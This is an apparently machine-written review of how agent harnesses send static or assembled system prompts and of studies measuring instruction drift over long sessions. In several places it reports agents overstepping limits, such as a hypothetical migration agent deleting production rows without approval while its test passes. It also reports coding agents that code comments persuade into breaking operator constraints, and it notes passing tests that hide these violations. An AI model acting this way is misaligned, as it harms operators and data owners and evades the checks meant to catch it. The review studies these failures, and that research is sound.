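# Static and dynamically assembled system prompts in long tasks: effects on instruction adherence and drift in language models

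## What a model reads at each step, and two ways to write it

A large language model is a program that reads text and writes a continuation of it. Developers build agents by running such a model in a loop. The model writes a request for an action, such as a database query. Ordinary software carries out the action, and the model reads the result and writes the next request. The model should follow the developer's instructions throughout the session, but it often breaks a rule that it followed earlier. Developers can write the instructions once and send the same text at every step, or have software rewrite the text as the task progresses.

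### What goes into one call

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software converts the input text into tokens, whole numbers that each stand for a word or part of a word. The model generates new tokens, and the software converts them back into text. The result is either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to run a function. After a tool call, the software runs the function, adds the output to the end of the input and calls the model again. Each pass through this loop is a step. A turn runs from the user's message to the model's closing reply and can contain hundreds of steps.

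The harness is the software around the model. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026), which describes the open-source agent OpenDev, uses the word for the layer that runs tools, manages the input, enforces safety limits and saves the session.

A model keeps no memory between calls, so the harness has to send the instructions, tool descriptions and history again at every step. Codex works this way, and so does the interface to Anthropic's Claude models by default, according to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*. Anthropic is also testing message threads, which let the harness send only what is new because Anthropic's servers store the conversation, though the model still has only its input to work from on each call.

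The input therefore grows with every step, up to the context window, which is the maximum number of input and output tokens combined that one call can hold. When the input nears that limit, the harness usually replaces older history with a shorter version, a process called compaction.

Each message in the input has a role that labels where the text came from. Bolin lists four, in falling order of priority: system, developer, user and assistant (the model's own earlier output). The system prompt is the block of standing instructions near the top. If a user's message conflicts with it, the model is supposed to follow the system prompt. Models learn to do this in training, but no software guarantees it.

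### Static and assembled prompts

A static prompt is a set of instructions that someone writes once and the harness sends unchanged at every step of a session. An assembled prompt is a set of instructions that software builds anew for a step from stored rules, the current stage and the task state (the record of what is done, open, blocked or cancelled).

*Beyond IVR* (2026), a study of customer-support agents, contains a clear example of each. Its static agent gets a company's whole procedure in one system prompt, with every branch written as an if-then statement and every tool listed. Its dynamic agent gets one stage of the procedure at a time. A state machine, a program that stores the current stage and the conditions for leaving it, swaps in a new prompt and set of tools at each transition.

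Assembly goes roughly like this:

1. The harness reads the task state. In the agent framework that LangChain's *Context engineering* documents, it can also draw on a long-term store and on fixed configuration.
2. It selects the rules that apply. The simplest method attaches a condition to each rule: OpenDev loads its instructions for the version-control program git only inside a git repository. Franko (2026), in *Dynamic System Instructions and Tool Exposure for Efficient Agentic LLMs*, proposes a search instead. Software cuts the instructions into chunks of 200 to 600 tokens, scores each chunk against the current request, and takes the best value per token until a budget runs out.
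3. It renders the selection as text, filling in names and values and joining the pieces in a set order.
4. It places that text somewhere in the input.
5. It calls the model and runs any tool call that comes back.
6. It updates the task state. In *Beyond IVR* a control program interprets the tool's response and picks the next stage. Codex also gives the model a tool for revising its own plan.

When software selects the instructions for an assembled prompt, it can leave out a rule, and the model then never sees it. This can't happen with a static prompt. Franko guards against this by including a small block of safety rules in every prompt, whatever the search returns. Sending every instruction would also avoid the problem, but irrelevant instructions take up room and, as Bui argues, dilute the ones that matter.

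### Four choices inside the word "dynamic"

"Dynamic" is a slippery label for all this, because it covers several decisions that a developer can make separately.

Prompts can differ in which text changes, where the changed text goes and when the prompt is assembled. The text that changes may be the rules, the record of progress, the list of tools or just a line about the working directory. It may go into the system prompt at the top or into a new message near the end, under a system, developer or user role. *Building scalable AI agents with modular prompt transpilation* (Mahesh, 2026) describes prompts that a build program assembles from shared modules and variables before the agent is deployed. These compiled instructions don't change during a session, so they form a static prompt.

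The last choice is whether new text replaces the old text or is added to it. When a user changes Codex's permissions halfway through a session, the harness appends a message with the new permissions and keeps the original, so the model reads both. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* states that in such cases later system messages take precedence over earlier ones. It also describes an option between replacing and adding, a message that the model receives only until the next user message or tool result arrives. The harness keeps sending the message after that, but the server no longer shows it to the model.

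Nous Research's *Prompt Assembly*, the documentation for an agent called Hermes, shows that one product can make different choices for different material. Hermes puts a snapshot of its saved memories in the system prompt. If it saves a new memory mid-session, the file on disk changes at once, but the prompt doesn't change until a new session or a compaction triggers a rebuild. Other material, such as text from plug-ins, goes into the current user message for a single call.

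| Mechanism | What changes | Where it goes | When | What happens to the old text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic agent in *Beyond IVR* | Instructions and tools for one stage | The prompt itself | At each transition | New text replaces it |
| Codex settings (Bolin) | Permissions, working directory | A new message, developer or user role | When the setting changes | It stays |
| OpenDev reminders (Bui) | One short restated instruction | A new message, user role | When the harness detects a known problem | It stays |
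| Hermes memory (Nous Research) | Snapshot of saved facts | Late in the system prompt | New session or compaction | New text replaces it |
| Turn-scoped messages (Anthropic) | Whatever the developer appends | A new message, system role | As often as the harness appends one | It drops out of view |

Nearly every documented deployed system combines static and dynamically assembled text. In OpenDev, the harness builds the message list before each call from six sources: the system prompt, persistent project and user rules, attached files, the history, reminders and the current request. Yet 80 to 90 percent of the system prompt is typically stable, partly because providers charge less for opening text that exactly matches an earlier input. *How Claude Code Builds a System Prompt* (2026), which draws on leaked source code for Anthropic's coding agent, found a similar mixture, with some components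 always present and others included only under certain conditions. Mahesh also recommends a fixed base for identity and safety, with the agent fetching task-specific instructions as it needs them.

This complicates any experiment that compares static and dynamic prompts. The two agents in *Beyond IVR* differ in how much of the procedure the model sees, how often the text changes, and which tools are available, so a gap between their scores can't by itself show which of these caused it.

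### A migration in 40 steps

Suppose an agent has to move a company's customer database to a new layout in 40 steps. It works in a staging copy, a duplicate that customers never touch, but its password also works on the live production database. The operator sets three constraints, or instructions about how the agent may do the job. One is a prohibition (never write to production), one is a requirement (log every change), and one is a conditional requirement (ask before deleting).

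The example below shows what the model reads at two points under each design, without the tool descriptions. In this example, the assembled design replaces the system prompt at every step.

| | Static prompt | Assembled prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Step 2, instructions | "Migrate the customer database to the new layout, working in staging. Never write to production. Log every change. Ask before deleting." | "Task: migrate the customer database to the new layout, working in staging. Stage: survey. Done: table list. Next: read the column definitions. This stage makes no changes. Never write to production." |
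| Step 2, history | The operator's request; one tool call and its result | The same |
| Step 30, instructions | "Migrate the customer database to the new layout, working in staging. Never write to production. Log every change. Ask before deleting." | "Task: migrate the customer database to the new layout, working in staging. Stage: clean-up. Done: all 18 tables copied. Next: remove duplicate customer rows from staging. This step deletes rows and no approval is on file, so ask first. Log every change. Never write to production." |
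| Step 30, history | The operator's request; 29 tool calls and their results | The same |

If each tool call and its result take 2,000 tokens, the static instructions precede about 2,000 tokens of history at step 2 and 58,000 at step 30, with the same wording each time. The assembled prompt at step 30 ties the rule about deletion to the deletion that is about to happen, but it still comes before the same 58,000 tokens. Rewriting an instruction doesn't move it, so the harness would have to place it near the end as a separate step.

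The assembled version also repeats any errors in the harness's records. If the harness had wrongly recorded an approval at step 25, the model would read at step 30 that it may go ahead. A static prompt can't introduce this error because it has no approval field.

### Adherence, consistency and success

Adherence is the share of occasions on which the model's output or action satisfies an instruction that applies. If an agent told to log every change makes 20 changes and logs 17, its adherence to that instruction is 85 percent. Drift is a change over the session away from what the original instructions specify, such as logging all of the first ten changes but only seven of the last ten. Consistency is whether the agent does the same thing on repeated runs of the same task. Task success is whether the agent completes the task.

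An agent can complete its task while breaking a constraint. Suppose that at step 30 it deletes the duplicate customers from production without asking for approval, then copies the cleaned table back to staging. The staging database is now correct, so a test that checks only staging passes. An agent can also follow every rule without completing its task, for example if it asks for approval, gets no reply and stops.

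Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for violations in runs that τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated airline and retail customer service, had scored as successes. They found at least one violation in about 27 percent of GPT-5's successful runs and 76 to 78 percent of Mistral-Large-3's, with Kimi-K2-Thinking in between. They counted misquoting a policy to the customer or leaving a question unanswered as violations, so the rate of forbidden actions alone must be lower. GPT-5 also served as the judge, but when the researchers checked all 131 flagged airline cases by hand, they upheld about 94 percent or more for each agent.

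Scores fall further when a model must succeed on every attempt. GPT-5 succeeded in 79 percent of single retail runs but solved only 58 percent of the tasks in all four attempts, and only 24 percent in all four without violations.

Agents also fail tasks while keeping the rules, and this may be the more common pattern when the rules are prohibitions. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested sixteen systems, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, on 555 customer-management tasks. On the tasks with explicit prohibitions, the systems respected them in 91.2 percent of trials but met all the conditions of the task in only 66.8 percent. An agent that does nothing breaks no prohibition, so a high score on prohibitions is weak evidence that an agent also does what the instructions require.

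How many rule violations a success score misses depends a good deal on what the test checks. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) found violations in 71 of 570 successful training runs on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool-using agents. On the airline tasks of τ², a successor to τ-bench, it found them in 1 of 152 successful runs in one set and 10 of 189 in another. The airline test compares the final database with the expected one, so a run that makes a forbidden write often fails the task as well. But the test doesn't catch violations reliably. Among runs of the model gemma-4-26B without added safeguards, 17 of the 98 that passed broke a rule.

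A test of the migration that compared the production database as well as staging would detect the deleted customer records, but comparing databases would not show whether the agent had asked first.

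## How far adherence falls over a long session

Measuring drift requires checking how well a model follows the same instruction early and late in a session, without repeating the instruction in between. A low score late in the session is little evidence of drift by itself, because the model may have ignored the instruction from the start.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* that LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its system prompt within eight rounds of conversation, and that GPT-3.5 drifted too. They had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other, each with its own system prompt, such as an instruction to reply in French. To test a copy at a given round, they replaced the incoming message with a fixed question, and a short program scored the answer from 0 to 1. They wrote 100 system prompts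 and averaged the scores across 200 conversations between random pairs. The tested copy of LLaMA2 also began to follow the other copy's instruction, which it had never seen and could only have picked up from the other's messages.

Both models are very old now, and eight rounds of chat is a short session for an agent.

### Eight formatting rules over 25 turns

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports 4,416 trials across 12 models. In each trial, the model helps debug a web application using tools that return canned data. At turn 2, the user tells it to read a policy file and acknowledge the eight rules inside, then never mentions the rules again. At turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, the user asks for a detailed summary of the incident, and a program uses text matching to check the summary against each rule. Nearly every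 combination of model, summary turn and condition had 30 trials.

Three of the rules are requirements and five are prohibitions. These are the results for Mistral Large 3, as the percentage of summaries that satisfied each rule:

| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 13 | Turn 16 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bullet points | 73 | 53 | 37 | 33 | 27 | 20 |
| No code blocks | 100 | 93 | 73 | 77 | 80 | 53 |
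| No headers | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 97 | 87 |
| No first person | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| No "however" | 100 | 90 | 97 | 97 | 93 | 100 |
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Include the incident number | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| End with an audit tag | 100 | 100 | 97 | 93 | 97 | 100 |

In Gamage's table, adherence to the ban on bullet points fell from 73 percent at turn 5 to 33 percent at turn 16, while adherence to two of the requirements stayed at 100 percent. Adherence to the ban on code blocks also fell a lot, but the other three prohibitions mostly held. These results support a narrower claim than Gamage's conclusion that prohibitions decay and requirements persist.

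Only three other models have rule-by-rule records, and their results differ. Gemma 4 31B satisfied every rule in every trial of this condition. Qwen 3.5's adherence to the bullet-point rule fell from 60 to 10 percent, but it also failed a requirement at every depth, leaving the audit tag out of more than half of its summaries. Nemotron 120B's adherence to the bullet-point rule rose and fell, while its adherence to the requirements improved from 37–57 percent at turn 5 to 87–100 percent at turn 25.

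The paper's most striking statistic, p < 10⁻³³ for Mistral Large 3, shows that prohibitions failed more often than requirements across all depths combined, but not that the gap widened with depth. The regression that tests for widening gives p = 0.04, which is much weaker support for the claim about decay.

Bullet points might also return for more mundane reasons. Models tend to format long incident summaries as lists. Longer summaries also have more room for a violation, and Gamage didn't adjust for length. A model that used bullets at turn 10 can then copy them at turn 16 because they are in its history.

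The amount of text seems to matter more than the number of turns. In a second condition, the harness added about 10,000 tokens of descriptions of 20 cloud tools, and adherence to the bullet rule at turn 5 was only 50 percent for Mistral Large 3 and 10 percent for Qwen 3.5. Across the trials, token count predicted failure but turn number didn't. The kind of text also mattered. In Gamage's tests, neutral tool descriptions of similar length produced 38 percent of the effect in Gemini 2.5 Flash and none of it in Llama 3.3 70B.

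It is uncertain how far these results apply to static prompts, because the rules came from a file that the model read through a tool, not from the system prompt. Text from a tool has lower priority than the system prompt, so models might follow the same rules for longer if they were in the system prompt, but the trials included no condition to test this. Several of the models, such as the March 2024 version of Claude 3 Haiku, were also old by the time of the trials in spring 2026.

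The abstract states that repeating the rules in time "restores compliance without retraining". That may well be true, but no condition in the experiment repeats the rules, so the study provides no evidence for it. Gamage only estimates when a developer should repeat them, which is before adherence to the bullet rule drops below half. That happens at about turn 10.6 for Mistral Large 3 and turn 7.1 for Qwen 3.5, but both confidence intervals reach down to turn 5, the earliest depth tested.

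### Rules with more at stake

*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did include a condition with the rule restated, and it tested safety rules on mostly newer models. Its benchmark, SCARBench, has 103 scenarios involving email, files, payments and similar tasks. A user sets a task and a rule, such as asking for approval before deleting any email. After some harmless conversation, the user asks the agent to resume the task. The researchers varied the length of that conversation and whether the user restated the rule at the end. They ran each case five times and counted the runs in which the agent finished the task but broke the rule.

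| Model | Short history, not restated | Long history, not restated | Long history, restated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 12.4% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.0% | 9.7% | 1.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0% | 8.9% | 0.2% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0% | 9.7% | 2.9% |
| Qwen-3.6 | 5.8% | 9.5% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4.1% | 31.1% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.9% | 25.0% | 17.5% |

This is good evidence of drift. Every model except Llama-3.1-8B could do the task safely after a long conversation if the rule had been stated recently, and after a short one even if it hadn't. Models had trouble when they had to apply a rule from much earlier in a long conversation. Even the long conversations, at 56 to 160 turns, had only about 6,000 tokens, a small fraction of what current models can take in.

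Shen and colleagues count a rule as binding until the user revokes it. That seems like the right default for a rule about deleting someone's email, but some of the violations may be misreadings of what the user wanted. A user who returns to a job a hundred turns later has arguably given a new order, and an agent could reasonably think the old condition had lapsed.

*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) found much less drift. The study gave seven models a standing rule, such as answering in exactly three bullet points, and checked adherence at turns 3, 5, 7, 10 and 12, with 25 checks per model at each turn. Between turns 3 and 12, adherence changed by at most four percentage points in six of the models, which is one answer out of 25, and it rose in three of those six. The seventh model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, fell from 64 percent to 54 percent.

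The other six models were then tested on rules about numbers, format and logic in longer conversations. They followed the rules in 94.4 percent of checks at turn 12, 95.8 percent at turn 30 and 90.3 percent at turn 50. These figures are rough because the samples are small and the paper's tables conflict. GPT-5.4-mini scores 98.4 percent overall, but its scores by type of rule average 89 percent.

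Whenever a model failed in the main test, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy to restate the rule. It could do so in 70 of 79 failures, so the models had mostly not forgotten the rules they broke. In the longer conversations, all five failures on numerical rules at turn 50 involved counting something inside the reply, so the cause may be difficulty with counting rather than distance from the instruction.

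A plausible reason why the two studies differ is how often each rule applies. A rule about the form of every answer applies at each turn, so a model that follows it builds up a history of correct examples. A rule about deleting email might apply only once, after a hundred turns, when the history contains no examples of following it. Neither study tests this explanation directly.

### Instructions that were in the system prompt

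There is less evidence on drift from instructions in the system prompt. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027) audited a GPT-4o agent that young adults had used to reflect on their careers in an earlier randomized trial. The researchers coded all of the agent's turns and compared them with its system prompt. In the larger of the trial's two studies, the prompt limited replies to one or two sentences. Early in a session, 82 percent of replies kept to the limit, but only 62 percent did after the fifteenth turn.

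The study randomly assigned who talked to an agent but not how long they talked, so the assignment doesn't help explain this fall. Sessions averaged about 14 participant turns, so the late figure comes only from the longer conversations. The agent also did worst in the activity that asked participants for three concrete steps with four details each, which is hard to handle in two sentences. Distance from the prompt and the workload may each explain part of the drop.

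In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) put constraints in AGENTS.md, a file that the coding agent OpenCode loads into the system prompt. The agent then handled 12 coding requests in a row. Each constraint favoured one value over another. For example, one required the agent to rely on a cached login for speed, and the opposite constraint required it to check the login again for security. In half the experiments, the code contained comments opposing the constraint, in tones ranging from a colleague's tip to a legal notice. The researchers ran each experiment ten times with GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1.

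When the constraint favoured speed and the comments favoured security, GPT-5 mini's violation rate rose to 100 percent by the ninth request. Under similar pressure, GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 increasingly declined to write passwords into the code, despite instructions to do so, and anonymised data they had been told to leave raw. They rarely drifted the other way. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted little overall, but comments led it to export personal data it had been told to anonymise.

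Without the comments, adherence fell much less. Haiku 4.5 rarely broke a constraint, and GPT-5 mini followed the rule about raw data throughout. The clearest exception was the instruction to write passwords into the code, which GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 broke more often as the session went on. A second model checked these cases for deliberate violations and found none, so they may have been mistakes.

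Rising violation rates under pressure therefore don't cleanly measure how adherence changes with session length alone, because by the ninth request the agent has read many more arguments against its constraint than it had at the second. The effect looks more like persuasion than forgetting, and it is strongest when the arguments agree with values the model already has from training.

### Persona drift in coding sessions

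*CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied drift from the manner a model learns in training, rather than from written instructions. For example, a model that normally says it has no preferences may name Python as its favourite language after hours of coding.

The researchers used recordings of 57 real coding sessions. At chosen points, they copied the history, added an unrelated personal question, saved the answer and discarded the copy. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how well it kept the assistant's usual manner. They then asked the same question after meaningless filler text as long as the history. The drift gap is the score after filler minus the score after the real history.

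In one session of 1,242 turns, 17 of 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30. Claude Haiku 4.5's gap was 0.83, while Claude Opus 4.1 had essentially none. The gap usually opened early and then changed little. Claude Sonnet 4.5's gap was 0.68 after one step. Sonnet 4.6's was still 0.04 after five steps, but it reached 0.68 by step 25 and was 0.60 at step 1,500. Across all 57 sessions, Claude Sonnet 5's gap was slightly smaller in the last third of a session than in the first, and compaction barely changed it.

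Text from an unrelated real session shifted the answers about as much as the session's own history did, which suggests that the models pick up the tone of working conversation in general rather than gradually losing adherence. The measured size of the shift also depends heavily on which model judges it. Across five judge models, Sonnet 5's average gap ranged from −0.12 to +0.17, so the judges disagreed about whether it had drifted at all.

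The newest measurements in this literature come from a September 2026 extension. Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, the largest of any model tested, while Claude Fable 5.1 had 0.16 and GPT-6 had 0.01. The gap measures manner, not rule-following, and none of the rule-following studies above includes these three models.

In one part of the study, the researchers followed the long history with a request for a single command with no introduction and no formatting. Four older Claude models complied less often than they did after filler, by about 18 to 53 percentage points. The request came at the very end, so a long history can weaken adherence even to a new instruction. Sonnet 4.6 showed no such drop when asked for exact output, such as one fixed string, and newer models often scored near the maximum on strict formats.

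### Does drift level off?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift doesn't keep growing but settles at a stable level. They measure it as Kullback–Leibler divergence, a number that is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate. The distributions here are the probabilities that the tested model and GPT-4.1 each assign to the next token, given the same conversation. If D(t) is the divergence at turn t, their model is

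D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + η(t) − δ(t)

where g is a systematic pull that depends on the current divergence, η is bounded random noise and δ is the effect of any reminder. If g pushes high values down and low values up, the divergence hovers around an equilibrium D*, the level at which the expected change is zero.

To test this, the researchers fit a straight line to the change in D from one turn to the next: change = a + b·D(t). The equilibrium, D*, is then −a/b. For LLaMA-3.1-70B on a rewriting task, a is 15.5 and b is −1.05, so D* is about 14.8. Every fitted b is negative, which they interpret as a restoring force.

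Unfortunately, plain noise gives the same result. Suppose the divergence at each turn, D(t), is an independent random draw around a fixed average m. After an unusually high draw, the next one will probably be lower because it will probably be closer to m. The expected change is m − D(t), which has a slope of −1 when plotted against D(t). The fitted slopes without reminders are −0.96, −1.05 and −1.43. These are evidence against drift that accumulates permanently, which would give a slope nearer to zero. But they can't rule out a slow rise hidden by the noise, especially as the rewriting task lasted only eight turns.

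One of the fitted slopes also contradicts the theory. In the straight-line version, each turn multiplies the distance from equilibrium by 1 + b, so the process is stable only if b lies between −2 and 0. For LLaMA-3.1-8B with reminders, b is −2.44, so each turn would overshoot the equilibrium by more than the last instead of settling towards it.

The evidence on reminders is mixed too. In simulated customer service, they lowered the average divergence by 6 to 12 percent. In the rewriting task, they lowered the estimated equilibrium for LLaMA-3.1-8B but raised it from 14.8 to 15.7 for LLaMA-3.1-70B. The paper gives two different baseline divergences for LLaMA-3.1-8B in customer service, 5.8 in one table and 0.42 in another.

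Even with perfect data, distance from GPT-4.1 would be a poor measure of adherence, because two models can both break more and more rules while the distance between them stays the same. In the customer-service tests, the models also played the customer rather than the agent, for about ten turns.

In some cases, drift may level off after an early drop. Persona drift in coding sessions seems to follow this pattern. In Gamage's trials, Mistral Large 3's adherence to the bullet rule fell 40 percentage points between turns 5 and 16, but only 13 more by turn 25. By then adherence was down to 20 percent, so even if it levelled off there, the model would still break the rule most of the time.

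### Which instructions fade, and in which models

Instructions to suppress a habit, such as using bullets, using code blocks or writing at length, seem to fade most. Instructions to add a fixed piece of text hold up better, even when they apply only at the end. The career agent's scripted endings appeared in 98 percent of sessions in the larger study. Qwen 3.5, which left out its audit tag, was an exception. In Zhu and Yuan's tests, models were best at retaining stated facts and worst at applying conditional rules.

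Some instructions never took effect, so adherence to them could not decline. The career agent was instructed not to validate everything automatically and to ask gently challenging questions. It praised or reassured people in 51.7 percent of its turns and challenged them in 1.2 percent. In the other study, where the prompt didn't call for challenge at all, the agent challenged people in 1.1 percent of turns. An early check would have caught this problem, and managing session length would not fix it.

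Differences between models are at least as large as differences between kinds of instruction. The table below shows the percentage of Gamage's trials without the added tool descriptions in which each model broke at least one of the eight rules.

| Model | Turn 5 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 27 | 83 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 23 | 70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3 | 47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13 | 47 |
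| Qwen 3.5 | 67 | 97 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16 | 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 87 |
| Nemotron 120B | 90 | 40 |

Most figures come from about 30 trials, so a change of ten points or so could be chance. Five models clearly got worse, by 30 points or more, while Nemotron 120B improved by 50 points. GPT-4o-mini broke a rule every time at both depths, so its adherence was very poor but did not drift.

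A model's maker is a poor predictor of how well it follows instructions over a long session. Google developed both Gemma 4 31B, which made almost no mistakes in these trials, and Gemini-3.1-Pro, the weakest of the seven models that Zhu and Yuan tested.

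## Why an early instruction loses influence

Researchers have proposed two main causes of drift. One is dilution, where the instruction becomes a smaller part of the input as the input grows. The other is imitation, where the model continues whatever pattern it finds in the history, including its own mistakes. The two causes require different fixes, so it matters which one is producing the drift.

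### Attention weights

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, its hidden state, and updates that list in a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The model computes a score for every token so far, which measures how relevant that token is to the current one, and converts the scores into weights with the softmax function:

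weight of token j = e^(s_j) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + … + e^(s_n))

where s_j is the score of token j and n is the number of tokens so far. The weights are all positive and add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model then takes a weighted average of the information in the tokens. Each layer does this several times in parallel, and each parallel copy, or head, has its own scores.

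The system prompt's share of attention is the sum of the attention weights on its tokens. If every token had the same score, a prompt of P tokens in a context of n tokens would have a share of P/n. A 1,000-token prompt would receive 25 percent of the attention in a 4,000-token context and 1 percent in a 100,000-token context.

Real attention is far from uniform. The static prompt in the migration example has about 25 tokens, so if all tokens had equal scores, it would receive around 0.04 percent of the attention at step 30. Models often follow short instructions at that distance, presumably because they learn in training to give important tokens much higher scores.

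### The system prompt's share in a real conversation

Li and colleagues tracked the share of attention that LLaMA2-7B gave to the system prompt over 12 conversations. The share stayed nearly flat while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between turns. If the model attended equally to every token, the share would decline smoothly with each new token, whoever wrote it. Li and colleagues suggest that the model's own words stay close to the prompt in the space of hidden states, while the user's words introduce new directions. They proved a version of this only for a simplified transformer.

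They did not claim that attention decay causes drift, and wrote that the data show "merely the co-occurrence of instruction drift and attention decay". That caution was right, because their plot covers one attention head in a 7-billion-parameter model, while the main drift results came from a model ten times larger.

Their remedy, split-softmax, directly raises the system prompt's share of attention. It replaces a share π with π^k, where k is between 0 and 1, and scales down the other weights to keep the total at 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 1 percent becomes 10 percent. This made LLaMA2-70B-chat follow its prompt more consistently but lowered its scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For the same loss on MMLU, split-softmax did about as well as repeating the system prompt before user messages, or better. It worked better than repetition early in the conversation but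 worse later.

Split-softmax is now mostly of historical interest because it requires changing the model's internal computation, which developers can't do when they use a commercial model through an API. But researchers have kept working on the idea, and *Rhea* (2025) describes an attention method that always keeps global instructions intact and filters the rest of the history for relevance.

### How quickly the trace of a prompt fades

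Attention weights are an imperfect guide to influence, because a token can have a large weight and contribute little information. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) instead measures a prompt's influence on the hidden states. Xiang gave a model two different prompts, each followed by the same human-written text, and compared the hidden states at each point in that text. Because the text is identical, any difference must come from the prompts.

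The difference shrinks roughly as t^(−α), where t is the number of tokens since the prompt. In trained models, α is about 0.55 to 0.7 beyond the first few layers. At α = 0.6, 66 percent of the difference remains when the distance doubles, and 25 percent remains when it grows tenfold. Pure dilution under uniform attention would give α = 1, leaving 50 percent at double the distance and 10 percent at ten times the distance. In untrained networks with the same design, α is about 0.2 to 0.5, so training makes the difference shrink faster.

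How much the prompts differ barely affects the rate. In the last layer of the trained Pythia-160m, α was 0.69 for two prompts that differed by one word and 0.70 for two unrelated sentences.

Xiang also proves an upper bound on the difference:

O(P(log t)^(L−1)/t)

where P is the length of the longer prompt and L is the number of layers. The P/t part is dilution. The logarithms come from relay, in which later tokens absorb information from the prompt and pass it on, with one possible extra round per layer. The proof assumes that attention scores are bounded and that hidden states don't shrink to almost nothing before the model rescales them.

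The bound is too loose to be useful at any length Xiang measured. The O notation omits a constant factor that grows exponentially with the gap between the highest and lowest attention scores. In the early layers of trained Pythia-160m, that gap is typically 17 or 18, which makes the factor more than ten million. For a 25-token prompt, the bound would only become restrictive after hundreds of millions of tokens, far beyond the model's context window of 2,048. The measured values of α therefore neither confirm nor contradict the theorem.

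The theorem also concerns only the prompt's influence given the text that follows it. It does not limit how much the prompt can affect later output by shaping that text.

### Giving the prompt extra attention

Xiang got more useful evidence by adding log(n/P) to the attention scores of the prompt's tokens, where n is again the number of tokens so far. If attention were otherwise uniform, this would keep the prompt's share of attention at a little over half, however long the context became. As a placebo, Xiang gave the same boost to an equally long stretch at the start of the following text. The results for Pythia-160m are below. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

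| Boost | α in the last layer | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | – |
| Half strength, on the prompt | 0.48 | +2.6% |
| Half strength, placebo | 0.63 | +1.3% |
| Full strength, on the prompt | 0.25 | +16.1% |
| Full strength, placebo | 0.53 | +10.3% |

A stronger version, tuned separately for each head, stopped the decay completely but raised perplexity by at least 140 percent. Results from such a damaged network are weak evidence about how a normal one works. The half-strength version provides more convincing evidence because it slowed forgetting far more than the placebo did and the model still worked.

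The boost also improved adherence. With a system prompt telling it to answer only in French, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct wrote 31 percent of its long replies entirely in French. A half-strength boost raised this to 94 percent. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the figure rose from 84 percent to between 94 and 100. In eight-turn conversations with a user who wrote in English, 78 percent stayed in French throughout without a boost, compared with 84 percent with one mild boost and 91 percent with another. These conversation results come from only 32 conversations per condition.

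As a side effect of the boost, more of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's replies talked about the instruction itself in their second half, up from 19 percent to between 56 and 69 percent.

A constant boost in attention to the instruction worked about as well as one that grew with the context. This weakens the adherence results as evidence for dilution, because extra attention might improve adherence even if the instruction had never lost any.

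These models are all very small by current standards, with 160 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and the texts were at most 2,048 tokens long. In the Qwen models, the decay slowed near the 2,048-token limit. The curve is a weak basis for predicting decay in a frontier model with 100,000 tokens of history, and Xiang leaves the question of scale open.

### Length or competing text

The evidence is mixed on whether length alone weakens an early instruction, regardless of the content of the intervening text. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that performance fell by at least 7.9 percent at 30,000 tokens even when the researchers blocked the model from attending to the inserted filler. Dilution of attention can't explain that loss, because the model couldn't attend to the filler.

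In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) hid a fact such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long context and asked Qwen2.5-1.5B for the code. With 32,000 tokens of visible neutral filler, the model was right at least 96 percent of the time. When Liu blocked attention to the same filler, accuracy fell to about 50 percent. Liu argues that the blocking itself caused this drop, because it creates gaps between token positions that were absent from training. When the filler consisted of similar statements about codes, some of which gave the river a different code, accuracy was only 11 to 21 percent at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

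The softmax formula shows why content matters. In the earlier example, the top token's weight of 0.67 falls only to 0.59 when ten irrelevant tokens with scores of −2 are added, but it falls to 0.40 when one rival with a score of 2 is added. Across five small models, attention on the correct statement explained 35 to 58 percent of the variation in Liu's measure of error, while context length explained 2 to 8 percent.

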